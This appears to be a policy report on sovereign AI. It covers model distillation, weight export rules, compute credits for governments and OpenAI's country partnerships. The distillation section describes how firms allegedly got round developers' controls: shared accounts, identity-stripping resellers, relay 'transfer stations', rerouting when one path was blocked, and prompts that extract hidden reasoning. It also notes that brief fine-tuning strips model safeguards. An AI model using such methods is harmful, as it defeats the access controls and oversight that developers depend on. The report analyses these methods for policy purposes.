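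The Tony Blair Institute expects national models of this kind to lag behind the frontier and to leave countries dependent on foreign chips and cloud services. It thinks the main benefit is that engineers learn to adapt models, and it advises against building a national model from scratch, the approach the Netherlands has chosen. A lack of hardware also limits the use of open-weight models, though less than it limits training. Gomes cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, 30 of them with the graphics processors that AI needs. Countries without such chips can download a small model and run it on ordinary servers.

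Many of the models that countries adapt in this way are Chinese. According to the Tony Blair Institute, Chinese models recently accounted for 50 to 60% of new open-model adoption, compared with 25 to 30% for American ones. Downloading a Chinese model, unlike using a Chinese-hosted service, doesn't send data to China, and some governments treat the two differently. India restricted DeepSeek's Chinese-hosted services mainly because of where they stored data. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Indian policymakers have privately treated DeepSeek's release as a blueprint for distillation and as evidence that a country can build sovereign AI with limited resources.

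### When distillation is unauthorised

Distilling closed American models has become much more sensitive. In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused six Chinese companies of distilling such models without permission: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies put the total at billions of tokens across millions of requests since at least late 2024.

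The agencies describe distillation itself as "legitimate and useful" but object to how the companies got access. By their account, the companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and sent requests through cloud providers and resellers that strip out information about the user. They also used "transfer stations", grey-market services that relay requests to disguise where they come from. When a model's developer blocked one path, automated systems switched to another. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) adds that some prompts asked a model to narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, a way to recover reasoning that the developer hides.

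Parts of the advisory look careless. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. It also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, though OpenAI had published that model for anyone to download. These errors are a reason not to treat every claim in the advisory as established, but they don't clear the accused companies, since Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar accusations based on their own records.

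The scale is also uncertain. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to CNAS, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that these came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. CNAS says that even one company's share would be "orders of magnitude" larger than DeepSeek's entire fine-tuning dataset for its R1 model, estimated at 6.4 billion tokens. If the total were split equally, each company would have had 50 to 133 billion tokens, which is about 8 to 21 times that dataset and so a lot of data, but less than "orders of magnitude" suggests.

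Nobody outside the Chinese AI companies can say how much of their progress came from distilling American models. CNAS explains that a direct test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and that no outsider has the materials to do this. Chinese models do best on science and programming tests, which could be because they learned from American models or because their developers concentrated on useful skills.

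### Telling the two apart

Distillation involves the same computation whether or not the developer has agreed to it. CNAS calls it "adversarial" when the access is unauthorised (for example, because someone got around a contract, an identity check or a regional block) and the resulting model serves a foreign adversary or a company under its jurisdiction. An Indian laboratory that distilled an OpenAI model in breach of OpenAI's terms would therefore fall outside this definition.

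To spot a campaign in practice, CNAS suggests four kinds of evidence:

- the prompts, such as large numbers of requests for reasoning steps or for grading another model's answers
- the customer's identity, including payment details and the age of the account
- the network, for instance whether a request's location matches the registered address
- behaviour over time, such as the same template appearing across many accounts, or a sudden move to a new model on the day of its release

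A partner country distilling with permission would look suspicious because its prompts and behaviour would match those of an unauthorised distiller. Only its identity and network address would set it apart, so the developer would have to register its accounts in advance. The developer would also have to see the traffic. It can see nearly all the traffic on its own API, but may see little or none when customers reach the model through a cloud company. Amazon, for example, promises not to share customers' inputs and outputs with model providers.

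A partner could be harmed if a developer wrongly suspected it of unauthorised distillation. The agencies advise developers to "subtly alter" their responses to suspected distillers, and The Next Web points out that an innocent customer would then get worse answers without knowing it. If a ministry trained a student model on those answers, the model would be worse too. Any permission to distil should therefore include a written promise that the developer won't secretly alter its answers, and the partner should check samples of them against an independent source.

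### China's response

A spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique used by companies around the world, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and accused Washington of double standards. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese firms on this pretext, but also offered talks. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, credited China's progress to its own efforts, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

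The ministry is right that distillation is common, but the American agencies had already conceded this. Its comparison with American companies is weak, because they can learn from Chinese models whose developers have published the weights. In Xinhua's report of the reply, the ministry doesn't address the specific charges about disguised accounts and proxy services. The agencies say only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", and don't accuse Beijing of directing them.

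Congress is considering stronger measures. In April 2026, a House committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish unauthorised distillers. A later bill would have NIST, the federal standards agency, help companies counter foreign distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Clearer rules could help partner countries if the rules define what a developer may permit as well as what it should block.

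### Export rules on weights

A developer that wants to share weights needs to be sure that its government will allow it. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued the first export controls on model weights as part of its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, unless their weights were already public. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule.

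The threshold was aimed at teachers and would probably have missed most students. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For a student with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 7.2 × 10²³, about 140 times less than the limit. Running a teacher takes roughly 2 operations per parameter for each token, so having a trillion-parameter teacher write all 15 trillion tokens would add 3 × 10²⁵. Even with that included, the student would stay under a third of the limit. A rule based on training operations is a poor measure of a distilled model, because most of the expensive learning took place when the developer trained the teacher.

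The rescission removed the threshold but left the department's general powers over exports in place. The department used export controls to force Anthropic's withdrawal in June 2026. Control of closed models now seems to depend more on decisions about particular companies and models than on a published number, so a developer can't tell from its training records whether Washington would object to a transfer. The developer would be wise to ask before giving weights to a foreign ministry, and the ministry should want the answer in writing before it pays. Published weights have been easier to export, since even the 2025 rule exempted them.

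India has sought political assurances instead. Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI 'kill switch'*, reports that the Indian government said the US had pledged continued access to AI after the Anthropic restrictions. Such a pledge has some value between friendly governments, but a later US administration could drop the pledge, whereas it could not switch off a model running on Indian servers.

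### A US–India distillation corridor

*Distillation Under TRUST* (Thakker, 2026) proposes a more formal arrangement, a "trusted AI model distillation and diffusion corridor" between the United States and India. The corridor would operate under TRUST, a technology partnership that the two governments announced in February 2025. Thakker wrote the paper for CSIS, a Washington think tank, and it appeared the day after the agencies published their advisory. The proposal is not the policy of either government.

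Capable open-weight models from China are winning over the Global South, which Thakker sees as a problem for both Washington and New Delhi. Thakker argues that the two could turn this common weakness into joint leverage by sharing American capabilities through distillation, and so keep Chinese models from determining the terms on which the world uses AI.

The adoption figures support the starting point, and Chinese companies are also building businesses around the free models. The Tony Blair Institute notes that Huawei has sold DeepSeek through its cloud services in South Africa and elsewhere in Africa, so a country that starts with an open model can end up using the rest of the supplier's technology. But "winning" may be too strong a word. An article in Lawfare argues that no country will win outright, because adopters deliberately hedge between suppliers.

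Any partnership would have to settle who may distil a model, which model may serve as the teacher, who keeps the resulting student model and where it may be shared. For example, OpenAI could let one vetted Indian laboratory train an 8-billion-parameter model for Indian languages on the outputs of a leading GPT model, and let the laboratory offer the weights to other governments.

OpenAI could enforce the terms fairly well during training. If all requests went through its own API, it could register the laboratory's accounts, limit the number of tokens and stop serving anyone who broke the agreement. Once the laboratory had the finished weights, OpenAI could rely only on the contract and the threat of refusing future access. That might restrain a laboratory that wanted another model the next year, but it wouldn't restrain governments that later received copies and might have no contract with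 OpenAI.

A ban on removing the safeguards would be especially hard to enforce. Gomes cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that training on a few dozen examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. An auditor could check the copy on an official server but would have no way to find other copies.

The student could leak in several ways. Someone could copy its 16 GB of weights onto a cheap memory stick. A user of any public service built on the student could distil it again without being bound by the original agreement. The laboratory's approved accounts would also be valuable to a reseller. This last risk is probably the easiest to manage, because OpenAI could see a sudden rise in volume or a request from an unexpected place.

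The harm from a leak depends on how good the student is. To draw users away from free Chinese models, the student has to be better than they are at something. If it is better in general, a leak would help the companies that the agencies accuse of copying. Leaking a student that is no better in general would do little harm, but few countries would have a reason to switch to it. The solution is probably to specialise. A student that is excellent in Marathi or Tamil, or at explaining Indian welfare rules, could be very useful to India while offering little to a Chinese laboratory.

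The developer's incentive may be the weakest part of the arrangement. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, the 150 to 400 billion tokens in Lambert's estimate would bring in $1.5 million to $4 million. In return, the developer would help create a free substitute for its API in one of the world's largest markets. CNAS observes that enabling a competitor costs a developer more than it earns from the distiller's requests. The American or Indian government would probably have to add something, such as a large public contract or a direct payment.

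Washington's own warnings make companies even more cautious. ORF America's *Securing Access to Frontier AI* argues for an India–US corridor that gives India access to highly capable models rather than permission to distil them. It suggests that developers hesitate to widen access partly because they fear the government will respond with licensing rules. It also predicts that America's treaty and security allies will get access first, and India is not a treaty ally. The paper treats preventing distillation by countries like China and Russia as the key concern in any such framework, so a distillation corridor would allow a trusted partner to do something that an access corridor tries to prevent altogether.

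A simpler alternative is for the American developer to distill the model itself and publish the student model. Outsiders then need no special access to the teacher model, and India gets weights it can keep. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports a similar preference in discussions held before TRUST began. Participants suggested a joint statement supporting open-source models, and there was a strong view that export controls should not apply to open weights. They hoped this would encourage Indian developers to build on trusted models instead of merely accessible ones.

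A corridor would still let an Indian laboratory choose the questions it put to the teacher model, and so decide what the student model learned, which public release doesn't allow. The laboratory could use material from courts, clinics and schools that an American company would be unlikely to prioritise. A small trial limited to a few languages and public services would test this at little risk. The plan to spread the resulting models around the world is much harder to defend, because the developer's control weakens with each new recipient.

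### Pressure on open weights

Public release could become less dependable for both American and Chinese models. The Tony Blair Institute notes that the Trump administration's 2025 action plan treats open-source AI as a strategic asset. But seven US senators have urged the Commerce Department to scrutinise Chinese models, and the annual defence bill ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Lawfare compares this to the earlier campaign against Huawei's telecoms equipment. The Pentagon order is far from a ban on open weights, but the idea of a ban is now prominent enough that Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks what one would look like and whether a government could implement it.

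Supply from China may also slow. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. A country that builds on Kimi would still have a working model, but it would be an older one.

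Gomes argues that restricting open weights without offering a supervised alternative would push people towards unofficial tools, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation. This seems likely for governments that have already built national models, since they have staff and services that depend on new versions. An American ban could stop new American releases but not recall the copies of Gemma already on Ukrainian servers. If Chinese companies kept publishing, the ban would also give Ukraine a stronger reason to build its next model on Qwen.

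## What are compute credits worth to a government?

Few governments will receive the weights of a distilled frontier model soon, but some countries already receive compute credits. The term "credits" covers three things, only two of which let a country train its own model.

API credits pay for requests to a developer's finished models, for example to summarise documents, write software or run a public service. Cloud credits pay for machines rented from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft Azure. The recipient can use those machines to run an open-weight model, or to train a new one and keep the resulting weights. Allocated hours are time that a public body grants a project on a public computer, or on one that a company has lent. They usually have no price, and the project can use them for training too.

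Even cloud credits and allocated hours are enough only for small models. At an illustrative $3 per card per hour, $1 million in credits buys about 333,000 hours on an 80 GB card. That would cover about ten runs like the one that distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a model half its size. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the leading training run of 2026 would cost $1.1 billion, or more than a thousand times the value of those credits.

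### Why the announced value is too high

Credits cost the supplier less than their list price. It pays for the electricity and machine time behind each answer, and credits that expire unused cost it nothing. Roughly,

cost to supplier = face value × share used × (running cost ÷ list price)

Suppose, for illustration, that a ministry receives $1 million in credits and uses 70% of them before they expire, and that the supplier's running cost is 40% of its list price. The supplier then spends $280,000. If the ministry could have bought the same service at half the list price, the credits save it at most $350,000.

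Credits also tie the recipient to one supplier. Unlike cash, a credit for Claude can't pay for ChatGPT, a server or an engineer's salary.

*Federal AI Contracts Face Higher Costs as Subsidies End* (Blake, 2026) describes current API prices as below a sustainable level, so list prices may not last. Credits can still be cheap to give, because a supplier can earn more from each answer than the answer costs to produce and still not recover what it spends on training models and building data centres.

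Suppliers probably give credits mainly to win later sales. Blake reports that cloud companies offer startups up to $350,000 in credits, presumably because a few of those startups will grow into large customers. Suppliers also gain publicity and goodwill. Some credits also serve security, such as those Anthropic gives to cyber defenders under Project Glasswing.

### How long would $1 million last?

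If a government's 20,000 officials each used 200,000 tokens every working day (roughly 150,000 words of input and output), they would use 4 billion tokens a day in total. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, this would cost $20,000 a day, or $1 per official. A $1 million credit would last 50 working days, and a year of 220 working days would cost $4.4 million.

Real prices depend on the model and on the mix of input and output tokens. OpenAI's ChatGPT rates for GPT-6 Sol, its everyday model, are $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, costs five times as much. If three-quarters of the tokens are input, the average price per million is $4 for Sol and $20 for Astra.

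| Price used | Per million tokens | Per working day | $1 million lasts | 220-day year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative price | $5 | $20,000 | 50 days | $4.4 million |
| GPT-6 Sol, list price | $4 | $16,000 | 62.5 days | $3.5 million |
| GPT-6 Sol, half price | $2 | $8,000 | 125 days | $1.8 million |
| GPT-6 Astra, list price | $20 | $80,000 | 12.5 days | $17.6 million |
| GPT-6 Astra, half price | $10 | $40,000 | 25 days | $8.8 million |

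The choice of model affects cost more than the discount does. Astra at half price still costs two and a half times as much as Sol at full price, so a ministry that sends routine work to the cheaper model saves more than one that negotiates a good discount and uses the best model for everything. Repeated material also costs less, because OpenAI charges a tenth of the input price for cached text.

Prices fall with new models. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4 and $20, exactly twice as much as GPT-6 Sol, so a government that waited one generation paid half as much without any agreement. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the newest versions also use fewer output tokens on demanding tasks. Dennis and colleagues list falling API costs among the reasons deliberate benefit sharing may prove redundant.

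But officials may use far more tokens as they move from chatbots to agents. Blake cites an October 2026 McKinsey report that found agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as simple chatbot queries. If all the work in the example moved to agents at $5 per million tokens, the yearly cost would rise from $4.4 million to between $22 million and $132 million, and the $1 million credit would last at most ten days and possibly less than two. A credit sized for a chatbot trial is therefore a poor guide to what a ministry will spend once it automates whole procedures.

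### Half price for American public bodies

The discount in OpenAI's September 2026 offer to US public bodies is unusually clear because the company published both the normal and reduced prices. *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the normal licence fee as $15 per user per month, plus usage charges. From October 2026 to the end of 2028, public bodies pay no licence fee and half the usual price for usage, with no minimum purchase. The offer is open to federal, state, local and tribal governments, which employ about 23 million people. It also covers Daybreak Blue, a service for cyber defenders, though a stronger tier for testing exploits stays at full price.

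The licence fee for the 20,000 officials above would normally be $3.6 million a year. GPT-6 Sol at list price would add $3.5 million, for a total of about $7.1 million, compared with $1.8 million under the offer. The real discount is therefore about 75%, mostly because the offer drops the licence fee.

OpenAI specifies that each agency places and funds its own order, so this is a discount rather than a credit. With a discount, an agency pays from the first day and learns what its use costs, which it might not notice with a credit until the credit ran out.

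The agreement gives the buyer some protection. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) lists most-favoured pricing, which normally means the buyer gets any better price offered to similar customers. OpenAI must also report usage and savings to the government, and the two sides will review progress after a year. California made a statewide agreement with the same price terms in December 2026, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California's public servants*.

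Half price was still a steep increase for existing users. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, had begun with much cheaper deals under a programme called OneGov. In August 2025 it offered ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). An agency with the 20,000 officials in the example would go from paying $1 to $1.8 million a year.

GSA says its AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion and given some 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools, which is about $400 in savings per employee. GSA presumably calculated the savings by comparing the promotional prices with what agencies would normally have paid. If so, the figure has the same weakness as credits stated at list price, because an agency that would never have bought ChatGPT for all its staff at the normal price did not save the difference.

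### Credits for researchers

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project, which funds research into making AI systems behave as intended. At the launch, the UK government offered grants of up to £1 million each, along with up to £5 million in cloud credits from AWS. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic would also supply dedicated computing.

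The project started with over £15 million. By the time the AI Security Institute announced the first 60 grantees, it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute had joined. At $3 per card per hour, the AWS credits would rent about 250 cards for a year, which is plenty for a few dozen academic projects and more than most universities could easily afford. The cash matters just as much, because a research group can't do much with free machines if it can't pay salaries.

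The United States has a broader scheme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic research, launched a pilot in January 2024. The pilot began with 11 federal agencies and 25 private partners, and was open only to researchers and educators based in the United States, according to FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support*. The scheme is therefore an example of a state pooling donated computing for its own researchers, but it offers nothing to a partner country.

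*Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, UCR Research Computing's guide for applicants, lists all three kinds of support: time on hundreds of Nvidia cards for large training jobs, access to more unusual AI chips, and API credits for OpenAI and Anthropic models. A group can test its code on a small allocation before writing a full proposal. Microsoft contributed $20 million in Azure credits, along with access to OpenAI models on Azure, according to a copy of a January 2024 report by The Verge. NSF reports that the pilot went on to support more than 800 research projects. Divided evenly among 800 projects, Microsoft's credits would come to $25,000 each, or about 8,000 hours on a single card.

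### Credits in agreements with partner countries

The amounts in international agreements are smaller. Anthropic (2026) promised Australian research institutions AU$3 million (about US$2.1 million) in Claude API credits. At $5 per million tokens, the 20,000 officials in the example would use up these credits in 104 working days, though the credits can support a good deal of genetics research.

The Australian National University's share is AU$500,000. The university describes it as a donation and says it lets the computing school use Claude in more courses. Anthropic also offers up to US$50,000 each in API credits to venture-backed Australian startups working on subjects such as drug discovery or climate modelling.

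Anthropic says that under a three-year memorandum signed in February 2026, software developers across Rwanda's government institutions get Claude, Claude Code, training and API credits.

### What happens when the credits run out?

Critics object that free or nearly free access creates habits that the supplier later turns into sales. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government procurement law at George Washington University, makes this case about the $1 deals in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," Tillipman wrote in March 2026. Tillipman accepts that an agency may have no technical obstacle to changing chatbots, but argues that staff organise months of work around one product and that most people would rather keep it than move everything.

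Agencies also had little idea what they would pay once the deals expired. According to a reseller's page a month before then, agencies would have to renew Gemini at a per-user price, while the page for Claude listed only the expiry date. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, had said he expected suppliers to bring figures on usage and running costs to the renewal talks. An agency would need those figures before signing a $1 deal to know what it was worth.

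An earlier giveaway supports Tillipman's concern. In 2021, after a series of cyberattacks, Microsoft promised the US government $150 million in technical services. It gave agencies free security upgrades for up to a year and sent consultants to install them. The upgraded licence cost nearly 60% more than the one many employees had. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found that the Defense Department had resisted the upgrade for years because of its price, but started paying once the free trial ended. Many civilian agencies did the same.

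Former Microsoft salespeople, most of them anonymous, told ProPublica that this had been the plan. Microsoft replied that it was answering an urgent government request, that agencies were free to use other suppliers, and that the offer cost it a lot with no guarantee of renewals. Both accounts could be partly true. Many agencies stayed with Microsoft and paid, which is better evidence than either account.

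However, chatbots are easier to replace than a security system, and none of the three big AI suppliers went straight to full price when their offers came due in September 2026. OpenAI moved to half price. Anthropic extended its $1 deal by a month (Robles, 2026, *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month*). Google, which charged 47 cents per agency for Gemini, has extended its deal twice, most recently until the end of February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Competition between similar products seems to have left the government with more leverage than Tillipman feared, although the government is also an exceptionally large customer.

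Rwanda has much less to bargain with. In *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda's Government*, Sofi (2026) notes that the memorandum is non-binding but the dependence it creates may be hard to end. Developers are learning Claude Code on free credits while the health ministry designs its procedures around Claude, and Sofi asks who would be accountable if Anthropic raised its prices or retired the model. Sofi also expects benefits, including better tools for health workers and AI access for students who would otherwise have none, and sees Rwanda's decision as a calculated bet.

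Supporters of research credits also argue that they widen access. The UK government said that the AWS credits would allow experiments "beyond typical academic reach", and the costs above support this. The argument is persuasive for a project that has an end, since the team keeps its results, but less so for university courses, where students may get used to one company's tool and keep preferring it at work.

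The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reports that NSF is making it a permanent part of its research infrastructure, with a new operations centre. Researchers evidently still wanted the computing after two years. The count of 800 projects doesn't show how many could have continued without the pilot, or how many later became paying customers of the donating companies. The permanent version will still rely on NSF's partnerships with technology companies, so American researchers will still depend partly on what those companies choose to give.

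## What is transferred when a developer helps a country build AI capacity?

Compute credits run out, so governments that want something more lasting can ask a developer to help them build AI capacity at home. OpenAI for Countries is the best-known programme of this kind. A partner country can gain data-centre buildings, power connections and working applications, while OpenAI keeps the model and the US government keeps some control over the chips.

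### What OpenAI offers

In May 2025 OpenAI offered partner countries help with data centres in their countries, a version of ChatGPT adapted to their citizens, and continued work on security controls for its models. OpenAI and each partner would also raise a startup fund together, and the partner would invest in OpenAI's Stargate data centres, the first of which is in Texas. A government that accepted the whole package would be OpenAI's host, customer and investor. OpenAI gave no amounts in the announcement, but set a goal of ten projects in the first phase.

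OpenAI's security policy for the programme includes a principle of keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. A partner's data centre can be large and modern, but OpenAI doesn't intend it to be the most advanced.

In January 2026, OpenAI widened the offer to include education, health, skills training, disaster response, cybersecurity and startup accelerators (Osborne, 2026, *How countries can end the capability overhang*). The "overhang" is the gap between people who make full use of AI and everyone else. By OpenAI's measure, a typical power user uses about seven times as much of its models' advanced "thinking capabilities" as a typical user. Among more than 70 countries with high ChatGPT use, some use three times as much per person as others. OpenAI produced such figures by using automated systems to classify users' messages (OpenAI, 2026, *Ending the Capability Overhang*).

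OpenAI's usage data weaken the case for building a data centre first, although the company has an interest in showing that countries should use its products more. Vietnam and Pakistan are among the top users of its agentic tools, which people there can reach over the internet. A government that mainly wants its citizens to use AI well may get more from training and subscriptions than from a data centre.

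OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with Chile is an example of this cheaper kind of help. OpenAI and the science ministry will explore using AI in the ministry's paperwork, and a joint team will set goals and write a first work plan. The memorandum is non-binding and does not specify any investment. OpenAI says the partnership builds on Chile's national AI policy and action plan. According to Constantin, the plan has 177 actions across 14 ministries, so OpenAI's part in it is small so far.

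Abu Dhabi's four agreements, signed the same month, are more ambitious. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* describes a project to convert selected regulations into a format that AI systems can read, so that AI can help officials with routine checks on permits and certificates. The emirate calls this a step towards the world's first fully "AI-native" government. The only pilot so far covers food imports. Officials make the final decisions, and each AI assessment links to the regulation behind it.

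The state oil company, ADNOC, will use OpenAI's GPT models on computers in the UAE. Mubadala, a state investment fund, will use AI to analyse investments. OpenAI also signed a five-year agreement with Inception42, part of the Emirati technology group G42, to spread AI through government, business and education.

### Who controls each layer

An Emirati official who uses one of these systems relies on a powered building, chips, staff to run them, a model's weights, any fine-tuning for local use, and an application. Each of these can belong to a different party. The table shows a typical arrangement, though contracts vary.

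| Layer | Usual owner | Who can withhold it | What the country keeps if the developer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and power | A local company, sometimes close to the state | The state | All of it |
| Chips | A local company or an American cloud company | The US government | Any chips that local owners have bought |
| Operation | A local or American operator | The operator | Staff who have learned the work |
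| Weights | The developer | The developer and the US government | Nothing |
| Fine-tuning | The developer | The developer | The texts and data it supplied |
| Applications | A ministry or its contractor | Whoever runs the application | Its rules and data, and any code it owns |

The state has the most influence over the physical layer, the data center. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* named the Abu Dhabi project as the first partnership under OpenAI for Countries, with G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. G42 leads the project, and Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The data center is therefore very closely tied to the state, even though it is a company's property.

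The UAE also provides the electricity. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the full campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current power demand. For a 5-gigawatt campus, that implies national demand of about 20 gigawatts. Few governments could promise that much power to a single project, which gives the UAE something to bargain with.

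A country that hosts a data centre also has to defend it. During the war that began in February 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target. The Straits Times reported in September that Emirati officials were rethinking the plan for a single campus of 10 square miles. Most of the later capacity would probably go to sites around the country, and officials were considering air defences, underground buildings and mountain vaults for the most sensitive data. G42 said work was going ahead as planned.

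The arrangement in Norway was more commercial. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway*, a joint venture between Nscale, a British builder of AI data centres, and Aker, a Norwegian industrial group, was expected to own the site in Narvik. OpenAI would be only an "initial offtaker", a customer that agrees to take some of the capacity. Under that plan, the Norwegian state would have gained jobs, taxes and a data centre under Norwegian law, but no ownership of the building, chips or model.

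A state that owned all the chips would still need a model's weights to run it. Stargate Norway was to have 100,000 Nvidia chips and 230 megawatts of power, or 2.3 kilowatts per chip including everything else on the site. At that ratio, the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi could power about 87,000 chips. If eight chips can hold a trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits, those 87,000 could hold more than 10,000 copies. But without OpenAI's permission, the UAE couldn't use the chips to run GPT, only an open-weight model or one of its own.

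Under OpenAI's policy on access to its models, "No individual or entity will gain such access without our direct approval." The company protects the models with cryptography and security features built into the hardware. If those protections worked, a government that seized the data centre would get the machines but no usable copy of the model, so it could stop the service but not take it over.

OpenAI also reviews the risks before each deployment of a new model, and warns that some advanced models may be too risky for certain places. A partner might finish its data centre and then find that OpenAI won't put its newest model there. This control makes sense for security, because every extra site gives spies another place to try to steal the weights. But a government should know before it pays for a site that paying doesn't guarantee it the best model.

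Handing over operation of the machines matters less than handing over the weights, but the operator can see how heavily each customer uses the machines, decide whose work goes first, and shut them down. An American operator must also obey American law. A local operator gives the country more control and trains local engineers.

Applications are the most likely to leave a government with something it can reuse. Abu Dhabi's machine-readable regulations, for example, are its own rules in a new form, and another company's model could also read them if the format is open. The ministries are less certain to keep the know-how, because Inception42 provides the consulting under its five-year agreement and could become as hard to replace as OpenAI.

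Keeping health or tax records in a domestic data centre can give a state control over that data, and OpenAI's original offer promised to support "the sovereignty of a country's data". But this doesn't give the state control over the model that processes the data. Sherwood News asked how "sovereign" a system could be if it was a customised version of OpenAI's technology and, in effect, needed US approval. OpenAI's phrase was "in coordination with the US government", which is weaker than approval, but US approval is legally required for the chips.

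### Adapting ChatGPT to a country

A developer can adapt a model by fine-tuning it, or by giving it detailed instructions or a library of local documents. OpenAI calls all such adaptation localisation. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes the aim as making local versions that still benefit from one global model. A partner country doesn't get a national GPT with its own weights.

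OpenAI is testing this in Estonia, with a version of ChatGPT for students that uses local curricula and teaching approaches. Governments can ask for local languages and accents, a different tone, and respect for local laws and cultural norms. Some rules stay fixed everywhere:

- OpenAI won't allow its models to enable severe harms such as violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance.
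- It won't allow their use for targeted exclusion or manipulation, or to weaken people's participation in civic life.
- It commits to protecting people's privacy when they use AI.

OpenAI makes further promises for products it offers directly to the public, such as ChatGPT. Localisation can't change the substance or balance of the facts. If a country's law requires OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT will tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. OpenAI will also identify anything it adds.

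Suppose an education ministry wants an AI history tutor that follows the national curriculum on a disputed war. OpenAI could let the tutor speak the national language, use the ministry's textbooks and cover events in the order schools teach them. The company wouldn't let the tutor leave out the other side's account just because the ministry preferred that. If the law banned that account, the tutor could omit it, but pupils would see a notice that something was missing.

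If a ministry builds its own application on OpenAI's API, the fixed rules still apply, but OpenAI's promises about notices and balanced facts do not, because they cover only the products OpenAI provides itself. A government that wants more influence over the answers therefore has a reason to build its own application instead of offering citizens ChatGPT.

These limits protect users from a government that wants a propaganda tool. They also let an American company make the final decision on what counts as a balanced account of another country's history, and OpenAI's announcement names no outside body to settle disagreements. Ukraine doesn't depend on a company's judgement in this way, because it can change the weights of its Gemma-based national model as it likes within the licence. In exchange, it accepts a weaker model and no outside check on what the government does with it.

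OpenAI's rules will face a harder test in the UAE, its first partner, than in Estonian classrooms. OpenAI says it wants to spread "democratic AI", which it defines as including preventing governments from using AI to amass control. Yet the UAE is a federation of monarchies, and its national security adviser controls the company leading the project. The ban on mass surveillance should apply there too, but outsiders will find it hard to check whether it does.

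### How Washington promotes and limits these deals

The US government wants American companies to win deals of this kind. In April 2026, the Commerce Department invited companies to form groups and propose AI packages for foreign buyers under its American AI Exports Program, which it later renamed the American SI Exports Program. The department's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) required each package to include hardware, systems for preparing data, models, security and applications. The departments of State, War and Energy could help review the proposals.

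In November the department chose 33 consortia. Some companies lead several, so Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) counts 19 lead companies, including Microsoft and IBM. According to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026), American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments from a "menu", and the companies get priority in talks between governments, faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal loans. Selection doesn't guarantee a contract or a buyer.

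A full package saves a small ministry from making five suppliers' products work together. But it could also make one layer harder to replace later, for example if the ministry wanted to run a French model on the American chips. How much harder depends on the package. Salesforce's includes other companies' models as well as its own, so a buyer may be able to switch models without changing everything else.

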